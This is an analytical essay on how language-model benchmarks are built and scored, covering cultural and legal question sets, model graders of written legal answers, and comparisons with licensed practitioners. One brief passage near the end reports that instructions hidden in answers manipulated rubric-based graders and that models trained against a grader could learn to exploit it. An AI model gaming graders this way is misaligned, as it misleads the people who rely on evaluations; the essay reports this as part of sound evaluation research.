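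Subtracting scores can mislead when one of them is close to chance. In Basque, the original Llama 2 lost 23 points on global questions and only 12 on local ones, which makes language seem to matter less for local knowledge. With scores corrected for guessing, the switch to Basque cut its global score from 67 to 31 percent and its local score from 24 to 6, so it kept almost half of its global score but only a quarter of its local one. Testers should report corrected scores as well as raw differences, particularly for weak models.

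The labels and answer keys need checking before anyone interprets a local gap. Etxaniz and colleagues inspected 50 local questions that the best models had missed. They could not find answers to some of them on the web, and the correct answers to others had changed over time. One question labeled local asks how many species of echidna there are, although echidnas live in Australia and New Guinea. Its options are 8, 5 and 3, but zoologists generally recognize four living species.

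The design also needs many questions. Suppose that a fifth of the answers change from right to wrong, or the reverse, between the two languages. With 500 local and 500 general questions, the difference between the two language effects would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, that difference was between 5 and 8 points for the commercial models, so a test of this size could miss it. Two thousand questions of each kind would halve the margin. BhashaBench V1 has more than 15,000 agriculture items, but someone would first have to label, match and translate them.

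## Can written answers be graded reliably?

Written questions avoid two weaknesses of multiple-choice law exams: there are no options to give clues, and the model has to identify what matters. They also seem to test a different skill. *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers (Nagl, 2026), cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but didn't improve their essays. GPT-4's own results on the American bar exam were weakest on the essays, around the 42nd percentile compared with the 62nd overall.

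The drawback is that a score for written answers depends on the grader as well as the model. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average.

### How a rubric becomes a score

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life. The questions are in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The 261 Indian experts who wrote and reviewed them include journalists, linguists, a Telugu screenwriter and a chess grandmaster. The ten subject areas include law and ethics but not farming or medicine.

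For each question, the experts also wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and a rubric of weighted criteria. A model grader checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

Suppose someone in Chennai asks in Tamil why the rice must boil over at Pongal, the four-day Tamil harvest festival, and on which day to cook it. An invented rubric might look like this:

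| Criterion | Points | What the model wrote | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the overflow stands for abundance | 8 | It "brings good luck" | 8 or 0 |
| Names the second day, Thai Pongal | 6 | The first day | 0 |
| Mentions thanking the sun for the harvest | 4 | Mentions it | 4 |
| Avoids customs from other states' January festivals | 2 | Avoids them | 2 |

Graders could reasonably disagree about whether "good luck" is close enough to abundance, and the decision changes the score by 40 percentage points. The answer earns 14 of 20 points (70 percent) if the grader accepts the phrase and 6 points (30 percent) if not.

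Errors like this partly average out over thousands of questions. If a model deserves a share s of the points, and the grader withholds a share f of the deserved points and awards a share g of the undeserved ones, the model will score

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g.

If a grader rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones, models that answer 30 and 40 percent of questions correctly will score 34 and 42 percent. The gap shrinks, but the better model still ranks higher. The ranking can reverse when the grader is more lenient with one model than with another, for example because it favors long answers or a style like its own.

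A very small grading bias would be enough to change which model ranks first on IndQA. According to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, GPT-5 scored 34.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3. If the rate at which the grader awarded undeserved points were 1 percentage point higher for GPT-5 than for Gemini, GPT-5 would gain about 0.65 points, more than its lead. The choice of questions could also produce a gap this small by chance. OpenAI's announcement neither names the grader nor reports how often it agreed with the experts.

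Grades also depend on the grader's instructions. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a set of 515 questions on regional customs in India, uses a Gemini model as its grader. An answer counts as correct only if every detail in it also appears in the reference answer. A model that correctly explained the overflow but added that people shout "Pongalo Pongal" as the pot boils over would not get full credit if the reference didn't mention the shout. Under IndQA's rules, the extra detail would normally not affect the score.

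### Keeping only the questions that models fail

OpenAI tested each draft question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for future models to improve but makes comparisons between companies unfair.

Imagine 1,000 draft questions and two equally good models, each of which answers 600 correctly:

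| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 450 | 150 |
| **Model A wrong** | 150 | 250 |

If the makers use model A as the filter, they keep the 400 questions in the bottom row. Model A scores zero on them and model B scores 37.5 percent, although they scored the same on the full set. OpenAI's filter was less extreme because it used several models, and a model that fails a question once may answer it correctly the next time. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could still disadvantage all its models. GPT-5's true lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore be larger than the measured lead, unless the grader favored GPT-5.

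OpenAI says it will use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models, but the filter can distort these comparisons too. GPT-4o, which scored 20.3 percent, was used to filter all the questions, while GPT-5 was used for only some. This difference may account for part of the 15-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The 23-point rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 is more reliable evidence of progress because GPT-4 Turbo was not used for filtering.

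The filter also makes the score a poor estimate of everyday ability. OpenAI removed most of the questions its models could answer, so a score of 35 percent does not mean that GPT-5 fails two thirds of the questions Indians ask it. If OpenAI had rejected half of the experts' drafts, and GPT-5 would have scored 90 percent on those, its average on all the drafts would be about 62 percent. OpenAI doesn't report how many it rejected. Even the full set of drafts would be harder than everyday questions, because the experts were trying to write difficult ones.

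This kind of selection also tends to keep faulty questions, as with the hard subsets of LingLanMedBench, although the experts' peer review should have caught some of them.

### Too few answers, or too few graders

Even with a reliable grader, scores from a tiny sample are unreliable. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, includes a cultural module of 300 questions, each with a four-part rubric. Most of the module tests country-specific knowledge, such as constitutional rights, public health schemes and the minimum prices guaranteed to farmers. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, scored 60 percent, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 30, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B each scored 20, and DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 10.

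All five scores are multiples of ten because the team asked each model only five of the 300 questions. Giving each answer zero, half or full credit would produce such scores.

To compare the best and worst models, the team counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half marks. Sarvam-M succeeded on three of five answers and DeepSeek-R1 on none of five. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 15 to 95 percent for Sarvam-M and 0 to 52 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The difference could easily be due to chance, whether the p-value is 0.222, as the paper reports, or 0.167, as the standard two-sided calculation gives.

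The paper advises readers to treat the numbers as indicative and recommends at least 50 questions per task. It still concludes that models need special training on Indian material, but five questions are too few to establish this. With 50 questions, a success rate of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and with all 300 it would be about 5.5. The questions and rubrics already exist, so running the rest would mostly take computer time.

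Llama 3.1 8B graded the answers of all five models tested, including its own. Its own score was low, which gives no sign that it favored its own answers, but nobody has checked its marks against an expert's. The paper recommends adding human marks or a second model grader.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), law faculty at a Japanese university graded models' essays on 21 questions in seven subjects from the national bar exams of 2021 to 2023. The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old. Each answered every question once without help, once with sample answers from earlier exams, and once with both sample answers and the relevant statutes. The models were prompted to apply the law in force on the date of the exam, so later changes in the law should not have affected their marks.

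The 189 essays averaged 25.6 points out of 100. The graders rated 162 of them "poor" and none "excellent". In the real exam, a score below 25 is an automatic fail. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, with 37.1 points when given both the sample answers and the statutes, while GPT-4o stayed between 16 and 18 points whatever help it got.

Each subject had only one grader, so we can't tell how much graders would have disagreed about the same essay. Essays on the civil code averaged 9 points and those on the constitution 37. The models may have been much worse at civil law, or the civil law grader may have been much stricter. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the same person graded all three models in each subject.

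Among the essays that received comments, graders complained about format, such as fragments in bullet points, in 10 of the 36 written without sample answers but only 2 of the 32 written with them. The models therefore lost some marks because they were unfamiliar with the expected style. Graders complained that a model had applied the law poorly to the facts almost as often with sample answers as without them.

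Graders can count some errors without judging the quality of an essay. A law graduate checked all 3,016 references to laws and precedents in the essays and found that 15 percent of the references to laws and 67 percent of the references to precedents were false. This check does not depend on how strict a grader is, and other benchmarks could report its results alongside an overall mark.

### When the examiners disagree

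In early 2026, three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council set three essay questions on partnership and company law. They graded 150 answers from 42 law students and practitioners and from eight models, without knowing that any came from models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) then compared the three examiners with 26 model graders on 15 of these answers. Every grader had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading rules.

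The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several graders and counts small disagreements less heavily than large ones. Alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for three leading models. The uncertainty is large because there were only 15 answers, and the 95 percent interval for the examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

On the ten answers to the first and third questions, the examiners and the models had the same alpha, 0.75. The difference came from the second question, and mostly from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. These are their marks out of ten:

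| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The Bar Council's rules give 0 or 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify which applies when an answer doesn't cite the decisive section of the law. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, while B and C thought the candidate had explained the substance of the rule without giving its number.

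Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the range used by B and C, and that none reproduced A's reading. The count of 22 depends on including models "near" the range, since only 16 of them averaged between 6 and 8 on these three answers. On the first answer, the three leading models compromised by rating the reasoning acceptable rather than good. No model was consistently as strict as A on these answers, but A is one person, and a larger panel might show that many examiners share A's view or that almost none do.

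High agreement among the models is not evidence that their marks are right. A model that graded the same essay three times could give it the same wrong mark each time. If a benchmark's makers choose the grader that best matches the average examiner, they will also tend to reject any grader that marks according to a minority view, even if the rules allow that view. The remedy is to state in the rubric, before grading, how many points to deduct for a missing section number.

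Average marks can also hide crude grading. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks to answers with the right conclusion even when it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments. Anyone choosing a cheap grader should therefore look at the individual marks.

### Fluent but wrong

In Poland, a model grader gave high marks to three legal judgments that human examiners had failed. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models worked under the real time limits and could search laws and past decisions. The official committee graded their judgments. To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 of 100 points and no fundamental error.

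Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the same three judgments, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis:

| Judgment written by | Substance (of 90): committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language (of 10): committee | Language: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The committee and GPT-4o gave fairly similar marks for language on two of the three judgments, but very different marks for substance on all three. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every judgment 0 of 30 points and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28. Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik's was dated before the appeal. GPT-4o's totals also didn't reflect the difference in quality between the judgments, as they were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee's.

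This is strong evidence that a model grader can fail badly even when given the correct analysis. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because it involves one grader from 2024, one case and three judgments. The criteria were also general. For example, "legal provisions" covered whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws. GPT-4o might have graded more accurately on a more specific criterion, such as whether the judgment correctly applied the ban on supplementing documents.

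The human marks are also open to question. According to the paper, the committee faulted Claude for naming a panel of one judge instead of three, and faulted GPT-4.1 for naming several judges when the same case required one. These criticisms contradict each other, so either the committee made a mistake or the paper misreports its comments. Correcting this would be unlikely to give the judgments a passing mark, since they failed by 13 points or more.

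### Comparing like with like

Model graders often seem to agree with people more than people agree with each other. This is partly because studies compare the model with the average of several people's marks, which is more reliable than one person's mark. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability was 0.58 for one professor's marks and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

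The table compares agreement in five sets of legal answers. The studies use different statistics, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The Thai figures are average correlations between pairs of graders, and the others are from Nagl's review.

| Answers graded | People with people | Model with people | What the model's marks were compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai bar essays | 0.60 | 0.63 | Each examiner separately |
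| German public-law exam | 0.91 | 0.91 | The instructor's marks |
| German case solutions | 0.63 | 0.76 | The average of three reviewers |
| US legal research | 0.64 | 0.71–0.73 | The majority of three attorneys |
| Chinese legal practice tasks | 0.84–0.88 | 0.72–0.86 | Several experts, on a sample |

In the first two rows, where the model and the human grader face the same test, they do about equally well. The third row seems to show a clear advantage for the model, but a fourth human reviewer would also agree better with an average of three than with any one of them. If single reviewers have reliability r, the expected correlation between one more reviewer and the average of k others is

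r / √(r + (1 − r)/k).

With r = 0.63 and k = 3, this gives 0.73, so the model's 0.76 is about what we would expect from another competent reviewer. The calculation is approximate because the 0.63 also reflects differences in strictness, which don't affect a correlation.

Correlation doesn't measure how strict a grader is, so it is a poor guide to whether marks are right. If a grader gave every essay 30 points too many, its marks would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The ranking would not change, but many candidates who should fail would pass.

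### When is a model grader good enough?

The best way to improve a model grader is to give it material written for the specific question. On the German public-law exam, GPT-5's agreement with the instructor rose from 0.58 to 0.91 when it had the sample solution and the marking scheme. On a set of criminal-law answers, it rose from 0.31 to 0.60. The same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so benchmark makers have to test the model they plan to use. Detailed rubrics also take a long time to write, and for the Chinese practice tasks experts needed about three hours for each item and its rubric.

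Nagl concludes that graders of this kind are suitable for giving feedback on practice essays, for scoring benchmarks if legal experts have checked the grader, and for assisting an examiner who still reads every script. Nagl develops such graders and acknowledges that this may bias the review in favor of them, but the conclusion is fairly cautious. No study has shown that a model can replace examiners when the result decides whether someone enters a profession.

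Written legal answers are hard to grade reliably partly because legal questions often have more than one defensible answer. Under German law, examiners may not mark a well-argued solution wrong because it differs from the model answer. Nagl found no study that deliberately tested whether a model grader gives credit for such alternatives. The same problem can affect benchmarks, because a strong model may find a sound argument that the rubric's author missed.

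Cheating is another concern. In one set of experiments that Nagl cites, instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9 percent of attempts. Training a model to score well with a particular grader could also teach it to exploit that grader's weaknesses without hidden instructions.

For ranking models, comparing answers in pairs may work better than scoring each one against a rubric. In JudgmentBench, lawyers judged answers that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers' judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared pairs, but only 0.15 when they used rubrics. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs, though it reached only 0.38. Comparing pairs can't show whether the better answer is good enough to use, since both may be bad.

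A language model can grade written answers reliably enough to separate models that are far apart, provided the benchmark has hundreds of questions with specific rubrics and experts have checked a sample of the marks. Its marks are too imprecise to settle a gap of half a point or to certify that a model could pass a professional exam.

Good results in law may not carry over to other subjects or languages. The nearest evidence for medicine comes from the medical benchmark HealthBench. On 34 criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is weak evidence that a model could grade an Ayurvedic prescription or an answer in Odia. A grader that reads Odia poorly could make every model look worse in Odia than it is.

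A benchmark's makers could check the grader's reliability by having two experts independently mark 200 answers in each language without seeing the grader's marks. The sample would include some well-written but wrong answers. At five minutes per answer, each expert would need only about 17 hours per language.

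## What does it mean when a model outscores licensed practitioners?

A model's exam score is easier to interpret next to the scores of licensed practitioners. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 38,279 multiple-choice questions from Chinese TCM licensing material and had 101 licensed practitioners answer several thousand of them. Nine of the 29 models tested outscored the practitioners. The best, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, beat them by almost 22 points. It came out in 2024 and is small enough to run on a laptop.

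### How the comparison worked

The questions come from a private collection of practice exams and from past licensing exams on the web. Much of the material was in PDF files, which another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B, converted into items with five options each. About 94 percent of the items have one correct option. The rest have two or more, and a model gets the point only if it selects all the correct options and no others.

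The team sampled 6,000 items, divided them into 40 blocks of 150 and planned to give each block to three practitioners. For each item, a practitioner chose an answer, labeled the subject, rated the difficulty from 1 to 5 and could flag the item as faulty. Some blocks didn't get three practitioners, so the comparison uses only the 4,801 items that three practitioners answered. The practitioners count as right on an item if at least two of the three were right, which happened on 64.94 percent of the items. Individually, they were right 62.5 percent of the time.

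The models had to answer within 16 tokens, so they couldn't reason in writing first. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | Parameters (billions) | All items | Items with three practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 7.6 | 75.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 78.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 | 75.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 | 60.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
| **Practitioners (majority of three)** | | | **64.9** |
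| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.7 | 26.3 | 26.4 |

All nine models that beat the practitioners are Qwen models. The study tested no model above 15 billion parameters, so it included no frontier models. Larger models would probably beat the practitioners by more. On the licensing questions that Hua and colleagues used, the small Qwen3-4B scored 76.6 percent and the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 95.5 percent.

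### Training data or size?

Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 39.60 percent on the full set, while Qwen2-1.5B, with an eighth of the parameters, scored 60.81. Larger models did better within each family, but often only slightly. OLMo-2, an American family, gained only about 5 points between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that training data predicts TCM scores far better than size does. They think the most plausible reason is that the Qwen models were trained on much more Chinese text.

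They are probably right about models this small, but the study can't show that Chinese text is the cause. Its nine model families come from three developers, and Alibaba is the only Chinese one. Something else unusual about Alibaba's training, such as a large share of exam questions, could produce the same pattern.

Experiments that change the training data and keep the model's size fixed are better evidence. Cheng and colleagues built a training corpus from textbooks and mock exams. Training on it raised the TCM-Eval score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning, from 28.74 to 77.35 percent. The starting score was unusually low, since the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.66 percent. Measured from that higher score, the gain is still 29 points, whereas the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored only 20 points above Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gain may come from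 practice with exam questions.

A specialized model can also beat a far larger general one. *Lingdan-V2* (2026) reports that a TCM model with 14 billion parameters scored 91.7 percent on the licensing questions from Hua and colleagues, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.1. But the general-purpose Qwen3-14B scored 87.6, so the TCM training may account for only a small part of the difference. GPT-5 also scored 87.6, which shows that an American developer's model can do well on this exam.

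### Why did the practitioners score so low?

An average of about 62 percent is low for licensed practitioners. Many of the 101 presumably scored below the pass mark of 60. The practitioners even missed a quarter of the questions they rated easiest.

The practitioners may have hurried. Their median response took 23.5 seconds, including the time to label the subject and rate the difficulty. At that pace, a block of 150 questions takes about an hour. They spent no longer on hard questions, with medians of 24.5 seconds at difficulty level 2 and 23.6 at level 5. Someone whose license depended on the result would probably have spent more time on the hard ones. The paper mentions no payment or reward for correct answers.

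Only extreme haste could explain the whole gap, though. If the practitioners could have matched Qwen2-7B's 86.7 percent by trying on every question, they would have had to guess blindly on 36 percent of the questions to score 62.5 percent. If they could have matched only Qwen2.5-3B, the weakest of the nine models that outscored them, guessing on about 10 percent would have been enough to produce that score.

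The practitioners may also have forgotten much of what they learned for the exam. The paper doesn't report how long ago they qualified, but the results by subject fit this explanation. Practitioners scored 73.0 percent on diagnosis and syndromes, which they use every day, and 50.9 percent on regulation. The best model led by about 15 points on diagnosis and by 37 on regulation, where it scored 87.9 percent. The models' scores hardly varied by subject, so the difference between these leads mostly reflects what the practitioners remembered, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a contrast between clinical reasoning and memorization.

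The practitioners may also have scored low on regulation because of where they work. The paper doesn't report where they are licensed, but the study's website used traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in mainland China. A practitioner in Taipei or California has little reason to know the mainland's rules on drug control. This can't explain much of the overall gap, because leaving out the regulation questions would raise the practitioners' score only to about 67 percent.

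Faulty answer keys could also cause a model to outscore practitioners. Huang and colleagues write that they excluded items that practitioners had flagged, but this seems doubtful because the comparison has 4,801 items, and 32 complete blocks of 150 would make only 4,800 before any exclusions. Either the practitioners flagged nothing in more than 14,000 responses or the flagged items are still in the comparison.

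Even so, wrong keys probably explain few of the practitioners' errors. Qwen2-7B agreed with the key on 87.34 percent of the 616 items that all three practitioners missed. If many of those keys were wrong, a model that knew TCM would have disagreed with them more often. This argument fails for any wrong key that the model had memorized from the original paper. The released responses could help identify wrong keys, because an item is worth rechecking if all three practitioners chose the same "wrong" option.

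### Had the models seen the papers?

Hua and colleagues suspect that past papers in the training data helped models on their licensing questions. The TCMQA results hint at a similar problem. The practitioners' items were a stratified sample of the full set, so each model should score about the same on both. Gemma-3-12B nearly did, scoring 1.3 points higher on the practitioners' items, but Qwen2-7B scored 11.7 points higher.

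Qwen2-7B scored only 76.7 percent on the single-answer questions in the full set, so a smaller share of multi-answer questions can't explain its gain. The items also weren't simply easier for every model. Qwen1.5-1.8B and Gemma-3-12B scored almost the same on the full set, but the Qwen model gained 5.8 points.

The practitioners' items may include more past exams from the web and fewer private practice questions, and the Qwen models may have been trained on those exams. Or the items may include more standard textbook questions, which would help any model trained on Chinese textbooks. Separate scores for the web exams and the private questions would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

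If 75.0 percent is a fairer measure of Qwen2-7B's knowledge than 86.7 percent, its lead over the practitioners falls from 22 points to about 10. The 10-point lead is a rough estimate because the practitioners might also have scored differently on the full set.

### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

In this study, the practitioners' results barely predicted the models' results, although questions that are hard for one group of test-takers are usually at least somewhat hard for another. Qwen2-7B scored 87.34 percent on the items all three practitioners missed and 86.50 percent on those all three got right. Agreement on which items were answered correctly, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.017 to 0.023 between each model and the practitioners' majority, and from 0.06 to 0.23 between pairs of models.

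The results for Qwen2-7B are almost exactly what one would expect if its errors had nothing to do with the practitioners' errors:

| Who was right | Observed (%) | Expected if errors are unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Only Qwen2-7B | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Only the practitioners | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Neither | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the third row, where the share of items only the practitioners got right falls from 53 percent with the worst model to 8 percent with the best "and then stop[s]". They take this as a sign that a better model is not simply a better practitioner. But the share stops at 8 percent because no model they tested scored above 87 percent. If the model's errors remained unrelated to the practitioners' errors, a model that scored 95 percent would reduce the share of items only the practitioners got right to about 3 percent.

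*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had far more people per question and also found a weak link between human and model difficulty. It used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. The correlation between how hard students found the questions and how many of 21 models failed them was 0.134. Of the third that students found hardest, 70.4 percent were answered correctly by more than 90 percent of the models, not much less than the 75.6 percent for all questions. Because nearly every model could answer so many of the questions, the number of models that failed varied too little from question to question for a useful comparison with student difficulty.

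The same study asked models to predict how hard students would find each medical question. The average correlation between the predictions and the students' results was 0.13, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.36. GPT-OSS-120B assigned the difficulty labels in BhashaBench V1, so they may be a poor guide to what Indian candidates find hard.

A weak correlation between how hard questions are for humans and for models thus seems normal in medicine. But Li and colleagues found some correlation even on their medical questions, and correlations of 0.30 to 0.39 on three tests of reading, writing and mathematics. The lack of any correlation is stranger for 29 models whose scores range from chance level to 87 percent.

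### Did the practitioners agree about the questions?

Huang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is real because the practitioners agreed among themselves about which questions were hard. All three people assigned to an item got it wrong on 616 items, compared with about 254 expected if they had answered independently. All three got it right on 1,696 items, compared with 1,171 expected. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.263.

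These figures show that the three practitioners' results were related, but differences in question difficulty may not be the cause. Each block went to three practitioners with consecutive numbers. If people signed up with colleagues or former classmates, the three may have had similar skill or made a similar effort. A careless trio would miss many of the same items even if all the items were equally hard.

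It is possible to estimate how much agreement this could produce. If the questions were all equally hard and only the trios differed, kappa would be

κ = s² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the practitioners' average accuracy and s is the standard deviation of accuracy between trios. With p = 0.625 and s = 0.10, kappa would be 0.04, about a sixth of the observed figure. To reach 0.263, s would have to be about 0.25, as if half the trios scored 87 percent and the other half 38. Differences between trios could therefore easily have produced some of the agreement, but they would have to be huge to account for all of it.

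This is only a possibility, because the paper doesn't describe how people got their numbers. The released responses could settle this if they show who answered what. A researcher could then calculate kappa within each block and average the results. If the average stayed near 0.26, the practitioners did find the same questions hard. If it fell close to zero, the agreement came mostly from the trios, and the models' flat scores would no longer be surprising.

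A mistake in matching the practitioners' records to the models' records would also produce results like these. The practitioners would still agree with each other, and the models with each other, but the two groups' results would be unrelated. The models' scores would also be the same across the subjects and difficulty ratings that the practitioners assigned, and they nearly are. Gemma-4-E4B's scores are some evidence against such a mistake, because it scored 17.5 points lower on the items practitioners rated hardest than on those they rated easiest, although the hardest group has only 86 items.

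Comparing a few dozen records by hand would rule out this mistake. The dataset also includes the original source's difficulty values for 99.8 percent of its items. Checking both sets of results against those values could show whether either set is inconsistent with them.

### What a human baseline needs

Test conditions can decide whether people or models score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 models the same 960 questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterward, they scored 66.9 percent and 13 models beat them. When they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they scored 81.0 percent and only 6 models beat them. The team also reviewed 101 reports on image benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit.

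*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the model's. Kang and colleagues add the number of participants per item and how well they agreed. TCMQA provides some of this:

| What a reader needs to know | What the TCMQA paper reports |
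|---|---|
| Number of people | 101, with three per item in the comparison |
| Qualifications | Licensed, but not where, how long ago or in which specialty |
| Recruitment and pay | Not reported |
| Time | A median of 23.5 seconds per item, including labeling and rating |
| Books or web searches | Not reported |
| Differences from the models' test | Practitioners could see whether an item had several correct answers. It is unclear whether the models were told |
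| Agreement | Fleiss' kappa of 0.263 |
| Range of individual scores | Not reported |

This is more than many benchmarks report, and the team also released the responses. The results are good evidence that a small model can recall Chinese exam material better than this group of practitioners could at that pace. They don't show that it knows more TCM than practitioners in general or would treat a patient better.

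A stronger claim needs a human comparison group that suits it. To show that a model knows the syllabus better than qualified people, testers should compare it with recent candidates who had exam time limits and a reason to do well. Juvekar and colleagues came close to this in law by using human scores from real Indian exams. To show that a model would make a better practitioner, testers should give the model and the practitioners new clinical cases, the reference books they would use at work, and the chance to ask the patients questions. Experts should then judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. In either test, each question should go to a random mix of people, so that one careless group can't make a set of questions look hard.

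A cheap first step would be to give 30 of the same practitioners new blocks of questions, more time and a bonus for each correct answer. If their average rose to 80 percent, five of the nine winning models would no longer be ahead.

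## Do examination scores show competence or recall?

Examiners can leave a lot out of a written paper because candidates learn it elsewhere. In Japan, people who pass the bar exam train for about a year in courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms, then sit another exam. Ayurvedic students in India finish with a year's internship. The small model that outscored licensed practitioners in TCMQA can't take a patient's pulse or notice that someone is hiding a symptom. Practitioners can do both, but the written questions don't test either skill.

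When a person passes a law exam, the pass is also evidence of abilities the exam doesn't test, because most people who know enough contract law to pass have spent years at law school, where they also learned to find a rule they had forgotten and explain it to someone. A model can learn the same rules from text without learning to do either of those things.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 80 of 100 human candidates could do the job, and 90 percent of those 80 pass, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Suppose also that only 20 of 100 models could do the job. Of those 20, 95 percent pass, but so do 80 percent of the other models, because they were trained on so much exam material.

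| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the exam | 76 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Could do the job, among those that pass | 72 of 76 (95%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |
| Could do the job, among those that fail | 8 of 24 (33%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The last row gives the best argument for using exams as benchmarks. A model that fails is very unlikely to be competent, even though passing proves little. Nobody can advise on an appeal without knowing or looking up the deadline, and an exam checks hundreds of such facts with little effort. If a model knows 60 percent of a syllabus, its score on 500 randomly chosen questions will be within about 4 points of that figure. A low score is weak evidence of incompetence only when something else caused it, such as an answer format that the model handles badly.

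Nagl describes a stricter way to judge a test, called argument-based validation. A score is valid for a particular use only if there is evidence for every inference between the answers and the decision. To conclude from a bar exam that a model can help clients, one has to show that:

- it chose the right options because it knew the law;
- it would do as well on other questions from the same syllabus;
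- it can use that knowledge in a lawyer's work.

### GPT-4's bar exam result

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use, with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. The score was 298 out of 400, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for written work. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted that score for the sake of argument and examined which test-takers OpenAI had compared the model with.

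OpenAI gave no source for the percentile. It matches a chart for the February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates are people who failed in July. The median February score was about 264, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4's percentile falls as the comparison group gets stronger:

| Compared with | Overall | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | – | – |
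| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

The two figures in the last row appear in different parts of the paper. The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The original researchers rejected the lower percentile, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a 2023 VnExpress news report. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the written work.

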